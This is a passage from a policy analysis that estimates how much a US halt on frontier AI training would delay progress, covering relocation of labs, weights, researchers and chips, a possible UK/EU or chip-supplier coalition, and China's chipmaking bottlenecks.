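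The public response from China has been hostile. The Trivium China Podcast, in *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, reports that the state-run newspaper China Daily called Amodei's proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), a Russian state-media report based on Global Times interviews, quotes commentators who see the whole American debate as a way to contain China. Telecom analyst Ma Jihua said American companies talk about slowing down to pressure China and stop competitors from narrowing the gap. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the talk a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments have not yet given them an overwhelming advantage.

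Amodei's proposals give the containment theory some support, since he wants tighter chip controls and less distillation as well as slower progress at the frontier. But the theory doesn't fit a US-only halt well, because a country trying to hold back a rival would not normally stop its own companies and let the rival catch up. Chinese officials might still distrust a halt if it came with new export controls, which the Sanders and Casar bill would encourage.

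Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, thinks the dismissive response hides how much AI regulation Beijing is already planning. She believes China takes the risks seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem, according to the Trivium China Podcast. A major security incident could change China's policy on releasing open-weight models, but she expects the government would close itself off, as it did with COVID-19, rather than share what had happened. China might then become more cautious without American officials finding out, and they could end their halt because of a race that had already slowed.

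Sinocism's *Sharp China*, a podcast on Chinese politics, gives several reasons why a pacing agreement is unlikely, and notes that the head of China's Ministry of State Security has emphasised risks to political security and data. Those concerns could lead to tighter controls on what models may say and where their data goes, but such controls would not slow training much. The 2023 delays also affected releases. Chinese regulators would lengthen the delay from an American halt only if they restricted the development of more capable models, which they have not done so far.

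## Whether work would move abroad, and what adding the United Kingdom and the European Union changes

The estimates so far leave out leakage, the share of halted American work that could resume in a country outside the halt. If even one well-equipped laboratory moved to such a country, it might become the fastest developer still running, and the delay would then depend on its pace instead of China's.

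OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" would drive AI development to places with minimal oversight, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper that disputes the argument. Industry witnesses have also warned of a brain drain to Dubai and other places that companies see as friendlier. Those warnings concerned fairly ordinary safety rules. A halt would give companies a much stronger reason to leave and the US government a much stronger reason to stop them.

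### Companies

A company can register a new headquarters in London or Toronto within weeks, but that alone changes very little, because its staff, chips and bank accounts would still be in the United States and subject to American law. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that to escape, a company would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property, and that the president could prevent this with powers he already has.

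Redwood points to two laws the government could use to stop a company from moving abroad. Under the Export Administration Regulations, moving controlled chips out of the country counts as an export even if the company keeps them, so the government can forbid it. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze assets and block transactions that involve foreigners, once he finds an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Neither step needs a vote in Congress, and violators can go to prison. A frontier company also couldn't leave unnoticed, because it would have to move millions of chips and hundreds or thousands of staff, whereas smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand.

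Redwood expects the US government to block a move to an allied country too, perhaps by prosecuting the company's leaders and denying the company American cloud services. The US government has pressed allies before, for example to enforce chip restrictions against China and to comply with sanctions on Iran.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* also appeared, objected that model weights don't seem to be under export restrictions, and that a frontier company could move to Europe without moving any chips, because it need not run its own data centres. The objection about weights is the better one. Renting would not help much in a halt, because a company in Paris that rents American data centres would still depend on their American owners, and a halt law would presumably forbid those owners to rent out chips for frontier training.

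No court has tested these powers against a departing AI company, which could argue that its weights and research notes are "informational materials", a category the emergency powers act exempts. The executive branch also controls the tools Redwood describes. If Congress imposed a halt that the president disliked, he could stop companies from leaving but might not be eager to enforce the halt.

Redwood argues that a company that abandoned its American assets would lose its competitive position, because what its people remember is probably not enough to compete with the companies that stayed. That part of its argument doesn't apply to a halt, because the companies that stayed would have stopped, and the people who left would only have to beat Chinese developers.

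### Model weights

Model weights are the easiest thing to move, since they can be copied to another country in hours. Companies that serve foreign customers from data centres abroad probably already keep copies there.

No standing US rule now specifically controls the export of model weights. The Biden administration created one in January 2025 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed most of the rule, including the category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

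The government has shown that it can act without a standing rule. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Kahn (2026) reported for Fortune that the order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June, the department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners from the order on Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.

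The legal basis for this was thin. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, and that three of its advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, held that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. The letter relied partly on a provision about foreign military intelligence that names particular countries, but required a licence for every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

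A letter forbidding a company to send its weights abroad would have a stronger legal basis than one about remote use, because sending the weights looks much more like an export. Such a letter could arrive within hours of a halt, but it wouldn't bring back copies already abroad.

The weights would give a foreign laboratory a model to train further and a capable research assistant, but it would still need people and chips to build something beyond the frontier. It could get much of the research help without the weights by paying for access, since existing models stay on sale during a halt.

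### Researchers

A researcher could move to London in the weeks or months it takes to get a visa and a contract. California doesn't enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, and the US government has no general power to stop people from taking ordinary jobs abroad.

Export controls can restrict what some of them do there. In October 2022, the Biden administration barred "U.S. persons", meaning citizens and permanent residents, from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence. Within a week of the announcement, ASML had told its US-based staff to stop dealing with Chinese customers, and the Chinese toolmaker Naura had reportedly taken its American employees off research projects (Gordon 2022, *Biden’s chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China’s semiconductor firms*). Later that month, the memory-chip maker YMTC reportedly asked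 Americans in key positions to resign, including some whom a senior engineer credited with breakthroughs in its chips (Jeong, *US Export Controls Leave No Choice*).

The same rule would not stop an American from training a frontier model in Toronto. Its current text in the online federal regulations (eCFR), *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, covers work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, foreign military intelligence, and advanced chip production for China and other countries under American arms embargoes. The chip provisions exempt Americans who work for companies based in the United States or in listed groups of countries, unless a company from China or another embargoed country owns most of the employer. BIS (2025), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, added in May 2025 guidance that Americans may need a licence to help train AI models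 for Chinese companies if they know the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

An American who joined DeepSeek might therefore break the law, but one who joined Mistral almost certainly would not. To stop Americans from joining companies like Mistral, Congress or the Commerce Department would have to extend the rule to frontier AI work in any country outside the halt. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a related strategy that would control advanced chips, large computing clusters and frontier weights, and possibly the work of Americans who support AI development in certain countries. It would have kept the technology with the United States and trusted partners, and excluded India, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

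Even an extended US-persons rule would miss many frontier researchers in the US, because a large share are foreign citizens and the rule would stop covering them once they left the country and gave up any green card. Trade-secret law would still apply to them, but it protects documents and specific secrets better than it restricts the use of general skill. Pressure on foreign staff could also push more of them to leave. Gordon cites a count by three American universities of over 1,400 Chinese academics who gave up their US affiliation in 2021, 22 per cent more than the year before. Federal prosecutors were pursuing scientists with Chinese ties at the time. The count doesn't prove that the prosecutions caused the departures, but more Chinese academics were citing a hostile working environment.

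### Chips and data centres

Computing power is by far the hardest thing to move. The US government can block the export of chips already in American data centres, and building a large data centre abroad takes a year or more. A laboratory that wanted to move quickly would therefore have to rent existing capacity there.

Today's export rules are loosest for the countries where an American laboratory could most easily work. Before November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, including the Gulf states, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The November rule added Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Data centres in Britain, Canada and most of the EU can still buy American chips without a licence, unless they provide a lot of computing power to companies from China or other embargoed countries.

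The new licence requirement has an exemption that would discourage a company from moving its headquarters out of the United States. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that recipients with American headquarters don't need a licence in the five added countries, although monthly reports are compulsory. OpenAI could therefore equip a data centre in Singapore without a licence. If it moved its headquarters there to escape a halt, it would lose the exemption and need a licence from the US government.

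The US government could close the gap in Europe and Canada quickly. The November rule took effect three days after its release, and Morrison Foerster notes that it preserved the worldwide scope of an older rule that controls foreign-made chips if they depend on American technology. A licence requirement for London would use the same legal mechanism as the one for Singapore, although allied governments would protest. The requirement would not remove chips already installed there.

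American chips could also help foreign developers without leaving the country, because data centres in the United States would still run existing models for customers. The AI Futures Project warns that a company under compute limits could have an outside firm generate training data with the company's models and send it back. A foreign laboratory could do much the same by buying millions of worked solutions from an American model and training on them, with American chips supplying part of the computation. Preventing this would require limits on what customers may buy, and companies that already struggle to detect distillation would have trouble enforcing them.

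### A laboratory with a tenth of its old compute

Under IFP's conversion, a laboratory loses 3.25 months each time its compute halves. A laboratory left with a quarter of its compute would lose 6.5 months, one left with a tenth (about 3.3 halvings) would lose about 11 months, and one left with a hundredth would lose nearly 22 months.

A laboratory that moved abroad might stay ahead of China with a tenth of its compute. If the leading American developers have 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, it would still have 1.6 times the Chinese amount, which would give it a lead of about two months. It would also bring unpublished methods and, perhaps, its weights. But by other estimates it would have no lead in compute. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, put OpenAI's share of the world's advanced compute at 5 to 10 per cent in 2025 and DeepSeek's at barely 1 per cent.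 A tenth of OpenAI's share would be 0.5 to 1 per cent, no more than DeepSeek had.

The laboratory could probably find that much compute. According to Federal Reserve figures from October 2025, countries other than the United States and China had about 12 per cent of the world's high-end AI compute. The laboratory would need between a twenty-fourth and a twelfth of that. Much of it was already in use, and American cloud companies control some of it, but a rich buyer could outbid other customers for the rest.

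The faster a relocated laboratory grew after moving, the more it would shorten the delay. If its chips and methods kept improving as fast as American developers' had before the halt, it would reach each level 11 months later than American developers would have without the halt, and so would the world. If China advanced at half pace and American work did not restart, the delay in reaching the level American developers would have reached after one year would fall from 26 months to 11.

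Suppose that the laboratory took 11 months to get past the old frontier and then advanced at only half the American pace, because it was short of new chips and had fewer colleagues to learn from. It would then need two years to make the progress that the American industry would have made in one, so the delay would be 23 months, only slightly shorter than if China led. If Washington stopped it from buying any new chips, it would soon fall behind China. Assuming, as before, that chips and methods each contributed half of American progress, a laboratory that had no new chips and found methods half as fast as the American industry had would advance at a quarter of the American pace.

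These figures leave out time lost in the move. If all work stopped for six months, the first two delays could rise by up to six months each, to 17 and 29 months. In the second case, Chinese developers would then get there first, so relocating would not shorten the delay.

A destination's access to chips matters more than its talent. Canada has Cohere, a developer in Toronto, and needs no licence for American chips. Singapore has data centres but now needs licences for them. The Gulf states have money, electricity and at least one serious developer. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy, a researcher at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic.

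If Bellamy is right, the institute is roughly level with the best Chinese developers, and it would keep running through a halt by any of the three groups. His estimate deserves caution because he was speaking about his own employer's model and gave no test results in the report. The institute needs American permission for advanced chips, so the US government could slow its growth. Still, a few dozen experienced Americans would probably help a developer like this more than they would help a new company with no computing power.

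### What happened to bitcoin miners and stem-cell researchers

The best-documented case of a computing industry leaving a country began in May 2021, when China started to shut down bitcoin mining. Miners run specialised machines that compete to guess numbers, and the network pays the winners in bitcoin. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which estimates where miners work, put China's share of global mining power at 46 per cent in April 2021 and zero in July. The world's total mining power fell by 38 per cent in June.

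World mining power was back to its previous level by December, so the ban in the leading country had delayed the industry's growth by roughly half a year. By the end of August, the American share had doubled from about 17 per cent to 35, and Kazakhstan's had risen from 8 to 18. In Cambridge's data, China's share then jumped back to about 22 per cent in September, which suggests that many miners who seemed to have left had stayed and disguised their locations.

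For AI, this is close to a worst case. Mining machines work independently, so an owner can fly them abroad and plug them in wherever electricity is cheap. Frontier training needs thousands of chips in a fast network, with heavy cooling and skilled staff. China also let the machines leave, whereas the United States would probably forbid chip exports. And miners elsewhere earned more as soon as the ban took effect, because the network adjusts to pay out about the same number of coins however many machines are running. The case therefore supports six months as an optimistic estimate of how quickly hardware could move if nobody tried to stop it. The hidden miners are less reassuring, because a government could likewise believe a halt had succeeded while AI work continued secretly at home. A frontier training run is much harder to hide than a warehouse of mining machines, but a small research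 team is no harder to hide than the warehouse.

Researchers behaved differently from miners when, in August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem-cell research to cell lines that already existed. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) compares American publications in the field with those from other countries, using related research as a baseline, and estimates that American output fell 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and then the gap narrowed.

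The recovery came from researchers at elite American universities and from Americans who worked with foreign partners. Emigration mattered less, although one prominent scientist, Roger Pedersen, did leave San Francisco for Cambridge in 2001. The policy restricted only federal money, so researchers could still legally use private and state funds and work with foreign colleagues. An AI halt would close off privately and state-funded work at home, but not necessarily work with foreign colleagues. An American could advise a laboratory in Toronto by video call, and a law that dealt only with training runs in the United States would not cover it.

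The study measures how much American scientists published, not how much progress slowed worldwide, so it can't be used to estimate the delay. Stem-cell laboratories are also cheap compared with frontier AI. A well-connected stem-cell scientist could restart in a new building with a few colleagues, and no government could block the supply of the main equipment, whereas an AI researcher who moved would have to wait for chips.

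The sale of new digital tokens was an even more mobile business. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) argues that American enforcement from July 2017 gave sellers reason to shift to Europe, since token sales were global by design and probably cheap to relocate. Frontier AI is much less mobile because it depends on scarce equipment more than most activities do. Full relocation is therefore unlikely, but ideas, advice and a few hundred people could still move abroad while the chips stay behind.

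### What Britain and the EU would bring to a halt

Britain's main contribution would be authority over Google DeepMind's researchers in London. An American halt could bind Google's foreign subsidiaries if Congress said so explicitly, as it did in 2012 for subsidiaries that traded with Iran. Google's London laboratory would then have to stop frontier work even if Britain had not joined. But American law could not easily stop British or French researchers from resigning and starting a new laboratory in London. To prevent that, Britain would have to ban the work itself.

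These researchers would probably be the strongest group outside China with no need to relocate. They know how to build frontier models and could hire colleagues who wanted to leave California. But they would lack Google's computing power, which the company would have to keep from them. The AI Futures Project puts Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15 per cent, probably the largest of any American company. A new London company with a hundredth of Google's compute would lose almost 22 months by IFP's conversion.

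The EU's own developers are much less of a threat. In September 2026, Mistral's best model had a score that Epoch AI's fitted trend for the frontier had passed in early 2025, so Mistral was about 20 months behind. Suppose a Chinese developer started 15 points ahead of Mistral and gained 7.5 points a year. To catch up in three years, Mistral would have to gain 12.5 points a year, which is close to the recent American pace, without newer American models to learn from. mtslive suggests measuring what share of each non-American release derives from the public capabilities of American models. Nobody appears to have published this figure for Mistral. If the share is large, an American halt would slow Mistral even if the EU did not join.

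Europe has little computing power for its size. The United States and China have 88 per cent of the world's high-end AI compute, and the other 12 per cent is split among Britain, the EU, Japan, the Gulf states, India, Canada and everybody else. If Britain and the EU have half of that remainder, they have 6 per cent of the world total, less than half the share the AI Futures Project estimates for Google. That is too little for several frontier developers at their present scale, but enough for one relocated laboratory with a tenth of its former compute.

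The EU already has legal powers over frontier models, but mainly over their sale. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk" and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, testing models, ordering their withdrawal from the European market, and fining developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue. These powers also apply to foreign companies that sell in the EU.

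The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A laboratory that moved to Paris could therefore train a model more capable than any built before the halt without breaking that law, as long as it didn't sell the model or put it into service in the EU. To join a halt, the EU would need its members to agree on a new law about training. France might resist, to protect Mistral. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act and would have to start from scratch. An American halt might be months old before either had a ban in force, and companies and researchers would be deciding where to go during those months.

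The existing powers could still weaken the incentive to relocate. A company that couldn't sell its new models in the United States or the EU would lose its richest customers, and investors would hesitate to pay for training. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, told NPR that a blanket slowdown would lock in the leaders' advantage. He might see an opening in a halt that left out Canada, but it would be less attractive if American and European customers couldn't buy the resulting models. A government-backed laboratory, as in the Gulf or China, would depend less on sales.

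### How much longer the delay would be

None of the forecasts above gives a figure for a halt by the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union together. The AI Futures Project estimates a year for the United States alone, and years or even decades for an international agreement that includes China. The figures below are therefore calculations, not published forecasts. They use the level that American developers would have reached after one more year without the halt. They assume that China starts seven months behind and moves at half the American pace, that the United States never resumes, and that a relocated laboratory loses no time in moving.

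| Fastest developer outside a US-only halt | Delay with the US alone | Delay with the UK and EU added | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese developer | 26 months | 26 months | None |
| A laboratory in Canada or the Gulf, with a tenth of its old compute | 11 to 23 months | 11 to 23 months | None |
| A laboratory in Britain or the EU, with a tenth of its old compute and half its old pace | 23 months | 26 months | 3 months |
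| The same laboratory at its old pace, if it could get a twentieth elsewhere | 11 months | 14 months | 3 months |
| The same laboratory at its old pace, with nowhere else to go | 11 months | 26 months | 15 months |

Adding the United Kingdom and the European Union would therefore lengthen the delay by between zero and about 15 months, and the low end is much more likely. A 15-month gain requires that a frontier laboratory would otherwise move to Europe with a useful amount of compute and keep growing there as fast as before, and that it would have nowhere else to go if Europe joined the halt. The US government has strong tools to prevent both the move and the growth, and Canada is an obvious alternative to Europe. The most defensible estimate is a gain of zero to three months.

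The fourth row shows why closing a single destination usually achieves little. A laboratory can move to the next best one, and if it has to settle for half as much compute there, it loses only 3.25 months. Adding Britain and the EU to the halt would matter more if the United States also controlled chip sales to the remaining countries. Licences already give it that control over the Gulf and Singapore. Canada would be the main gap, along with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

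The delay gained by adding Britain and the EU to the halt also depends on China's pace, because the slower China is, the more a laboratory that moves to Europe would shorten the delay. If China moved at one third of the American pace, a US-only halt would delay progress by 45 months if no work moved abroad, but by only 11 if a laboratory moved to Europe and kept up its old pace. Adding Europe could then preserve up to 34 months of delay. If China moved at three quarters of the American pace, the delay would be only 13 months even if no work moved abroad, so adding Europe could preserve only two. A government that expects its chip controls to slow China sharply therefore has more reason to bring in Britain and the EU than one that doesn't.

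If the United States meant to resume as soon as China caught up, a US-only halt would delay progress by about 14 months, and bans on frontier training in Britain and the EU could protect at most three of those months. For a short halt, waiting for Britain and the EU to pass laws could easily take longer than the time their bans would save. The United States could instead begin alone, require licences for new chips sent to any laboratory that took up the halted work, and ask Britain and the EU for the bans later. By these estimates, the chip controls would protect most of the delay, because a laboratory that can't buy new chips soon falls behind China wherever it moves.

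## What a coalition of all chip-supplying countries would add

Adding Taiwan, South Korea and Japan to a halt would stop few frontier developers, and an American laboratory could still move to Canada. The larger gain would come from a separate agreement to stop supplying China with AI chips and with the memory, machines and materials for making them. The three countries matter to such an agreement because China could otherwise switch suppliers. For example, a Chinese chipmaker that could no longer buy from ASML in the Netherlands might turn to Nikon in Japan. The estimates below assume that the whole coalition joins the halt and cuts off these supplies.

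Part of the cutoff already exists. American rules bar TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies and have restricted sales of the fastest memory to China since December 2024. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine to China. The remaining gaps are older lithography machines, repairs, some packaging tools and smuggling.

### Chip design and fabrication

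China needs the least help with chip design. In aiproem's interview *Paul Triolo on Chinese labs makings chips, SMIC, Huawei*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group says Huawei spent about ten years building a design team that was roughly on a par with Qualcomm's by 2020. Former Nvidia and AMD engineers founded some of Huawei's Chinese rivals. Software is a bigger weakness. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

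Fabrication is harder to replace. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre in its best mass-production process, compared with about 224 million in the TSMC process that makes Nvidia's Rubin chips. SMIC reaches that density only by exposing each wafer several times on older machines, which takes longer and spoils more chips. Triolo says over 90 per cent of SMIC's phone chips work, but a much lower share of its AI chips do, which are more complicated.

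Huawei's flagship AI chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, therefore has about half the arithmetic power of Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Huawei tries to compensate by linking up to 8,192 chips into one system, compared with Nvidia's 72. But chips at opposite ends of such a large system can't exchange data at full speed.

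Huawei's past output also makes SMIC look stronger than it was, because TSMC made many of Huawei's chips. McGuire says in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies (the bare pieces of silicon inside chips) for Huawei's Ascend line in 2023 and 2024. On Huawei's own roadmap, the 950 is less powerful than the earlier 910C. McGuire thinks SMIC may be struggling to make high-performing chips in quantity.

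Estimates of SMIC's capacity differ widely. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put its advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. ARY News' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) gives less than 20,000 for all of China in February 2026, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years and another 500,000 by 2030. Even at the low figure, memory may limit AI chip production now more than wafer capacity does. SemiAnalysis calculated that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month, but Huawei doesn't have enough memory for that many.

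### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is fast memory made mostly by SK Hynix and Samsung. Without enough of it, much of a processor's computing power goes unused.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, of which only about 240,000 contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 750,000 use slower, cheaper memory and suit only some kinds of work. The remaining 510,000 rely on foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled before the American controls or smuggled in later. By Epoch's conversion rates, those 510,000 chips supply a little over two fifths of the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out that year.

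China will probably close this gap before the others. According to Epoch, CXMT, China's largest memory maker, had the capacity to start about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects that to reach 100,000 by the end of 2028. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts China one generation behind in HBM, while Epoch puts it two behind. The two estimates may measure different things, since a company can ship small amounts of a new generation long before it can produce it well in volume.

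*Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was seven times that of a year earlier. This is weak evidence about HBM, because a worldwide shortage had raised the price of ordinary memory, but it does mean that CXMT has money to expand.

### Lithography, optics and Japanese tools

China is further from replacing EUV machines than any other part of the chip supply chain. In *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, Jacobs relays a Reuters report that a team including former ASML engineers finished a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The Chinese government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

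The mirrors and the light source are both major obstacles. Zeiss takes months to make and align a set of mirrors for ASML, and the Chinese institute developing a substitute is still several steps behind in accuracy. In the autumn of 2026, a Shanghai start-up called Langdao Silex showed a light source that it says produces more than 15 watts. Commercial machines need roughly 500 watts, according to The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* compares the claimed output to that of Western sources from about 2012. Even that comparison may be generous, because Langdao seems to measure the light where it is produced, before losses in the optics.

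Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, doubts that China can build a machine for mass production within the next decade. He is the main expert quoted in both The Tribune's article and The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, so the two articles offer roughly one opinion. South Korean chipmakers also compete with Chinese ones. Still, China will probably need several years to get from a first working chip to reliable mass production, since ASML needed more than 20 years to develop its light source.

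China now makes its AI chips with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion worth of these machines between 2024 and early 2026 and now have over 300 running. Chinese factories have begun making their own. They plan to produce five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Information, cited in CNews' *США принуждают главную мировую компанию в сфере микроэлектроники прекратить сотрудничать с Китаем* (2026). At 20 a year, replacing the imported machines would take 15 years, so China would have to expand production several times over to finish by the early 2030s.

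The home-made machines may not do the same job, either. For its best chips, SMIC uses immersion machines, which focus light through a layer of water to print finer lines, and Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* says that China has no equivalent in volume production. Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles* reports that the Chinese toolmaker SMEE says its machines have processed over ten million wafers on customers' production lines, but those are dry machines, which print coarser lines.

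Ending repairs of China's chipmaking machines may be the coalition's fastest way to reduce chip production there. American toolmakers are barred from servicing equipment in China's advanced chip factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would give allies 150 days to stop them and to adopt the other American controls. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says that without ASML's maintenance, the share of usable chips would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. A ban on new machines would take longer to have an effect, because the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough equipment for three years of expansion. Chinese engineers might also respond to a repair ban by taking machines apart and copying them, as they did with older EUV parts.

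Japan supplies etching, grinding and cutting tools as well as chemicals. Some of these matter for Huawei's main plan to overcome SMIC's limits, which is to stack two layers of processor circuits to fit more transistors into the same area. The first Ascend chip built this way is due in 2030. Epoch AI finds that export controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding two layers, many of which come from Japan, the Netherlands, Austria and Germany. The coalition could therefore obstruct the plan by restricting these tools, although the Chinese toolmaker Naura showed its own bonding machine in March 2026.

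The table combines these forecasts with some judgment about the dates.

| Step | Main suppliers in the coalition | China in late 2026 | When China could do without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | Capable designers, weaker software | Now |
| Fabrication | TSMC | SMIC, at half TSMC's density | Now at that density; the 2030s for denser chips |
| Fast memory | SK Hynix, Samsung | One or two generations behind | 2028 to 2030 |
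| DUV machines | ASML, Nikon | Over 300 imported, a handful home-made | Early 2030s |
| EUV machines and optics | ASML, Zeiss | A prototype | 2030 at the earliest, perhaps after 2035 |
| Other tools and materials | Tokyo Electron, DISCO | Home-made versions of some | Varies by product |

The dates also depend on one another. CXMT can't expand its memory output as planned if its lithography machines break down, and China can't mass-produce denser chips cheaply without its own EUV machines.

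The coalition's hardest problem may be persuading its own members. In November 2026, the Dutch government formally rejected the MATCH Act as a breach of sovereignty. ASML earned a third of its 2025 revenue in China, although CNews reports that the share fell to 14 per cent by the second quarter of 2026. China has also threatened heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. The US could try to impose the cutoff by claiming jurisdiction over foreign machines that contain American technology, but unwilling allies would probably enforce it badly.

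### How much China could produce

Anthropic writes that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027. These figures come from the upper scenario in McGuire's analysis, which assumes that Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, twice as many as in his median case. In the median case, Huawei produces under 3 per cent in 2026 and 1 per cent in 2027. Anthropic therefore quoted the numbers less favourable to its own argument, but did not say that they came from a scenario.

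Epoch AI later reached a similar result by counting memory. It measures output in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same arithmetic power on paper. It puts Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 and Nvidia's at 23 million, so Huawei makes just under 4 per cent as much as Nvidia, or 6 per cent at the edge of Epoch's uncertainty range. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would make about a million in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Its production would hardly grow in those two years because Chinese memory would only just replace the foreign stockpile.

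These shares leave out other AI chipmakers on both sides, such as Google and Amazon in the US and Cambricon and Alibaba in China. Epoch assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 per cent of China's domestic AI computing output, so including the others wouldn't change the comparison much.

China's AI chip production could jump around 2030. In Epoch's optimistic case, China starts 18 times as many HBM wafers a month at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028, but about 14 to 20 times Huawei's output in 2026. After a halt, how Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's would matter less than how it compared with the fixed amount of compute that American developers had when they stopped. This expansion would need many more chipmaking machines than China can build today,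 so preventing it might be the most useful thing the coalition could do.

The AI Futures Project thinks China could make significant amounts of its own chips in the early 2030s if the United States continues to enforce its controls as poorly as it has. It thinks strict enforcement that also covered key equipment and components could delay chip independence until the late 2030s. The group wrote this in 2025 and didn't show how it arrived at the dates, but later evidence on memory and EUV mostly fits them.

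Some analysts expect faster progress. Bernstein Research projects that Chinese production capacity for AI chips will exceed Chinese demand by 2028, according to Forkast. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers' sales to grow from about $21 billion in 2026 to 86 per cent of a $67 billion domestic market in 2030, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. These forecasts are compatible with Epoch's. If Nvidia can't sell in China, Chinese firms' market share rises even if they make no more chips. Morgan Stanley's figures also imply that Chinese suppliers' sales will nearly triple in four years, whereas Epoch expects Nvidia's output of computing power to quadruple in two.

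Huawei's progress on design is stronger evidence for the faster view. In September 2026, Huawei said its next chip, the Ascend 960, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months ahead of schedule and with twice the performance, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*. But finishing a design early doesn't solve the memory shortage. In Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, even Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst who often plays down the effect of American controls, names the most advanced lithography machines as a bottleneck.

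### Why a cutoff would act slowly

A cutoff would stop new supplies, but China would go on training models for years with the chips it already has. Chips would also continue to come out of Chinese factories, where a wafer takes about five months to become a finished product. If China's compute would otherwise have doubled every year and a cutoff stopped all growth, China would have lost only 3.25 months of progress after one year and 6.5 months after two, by IFP's conversion of 3.25 months per doubling.

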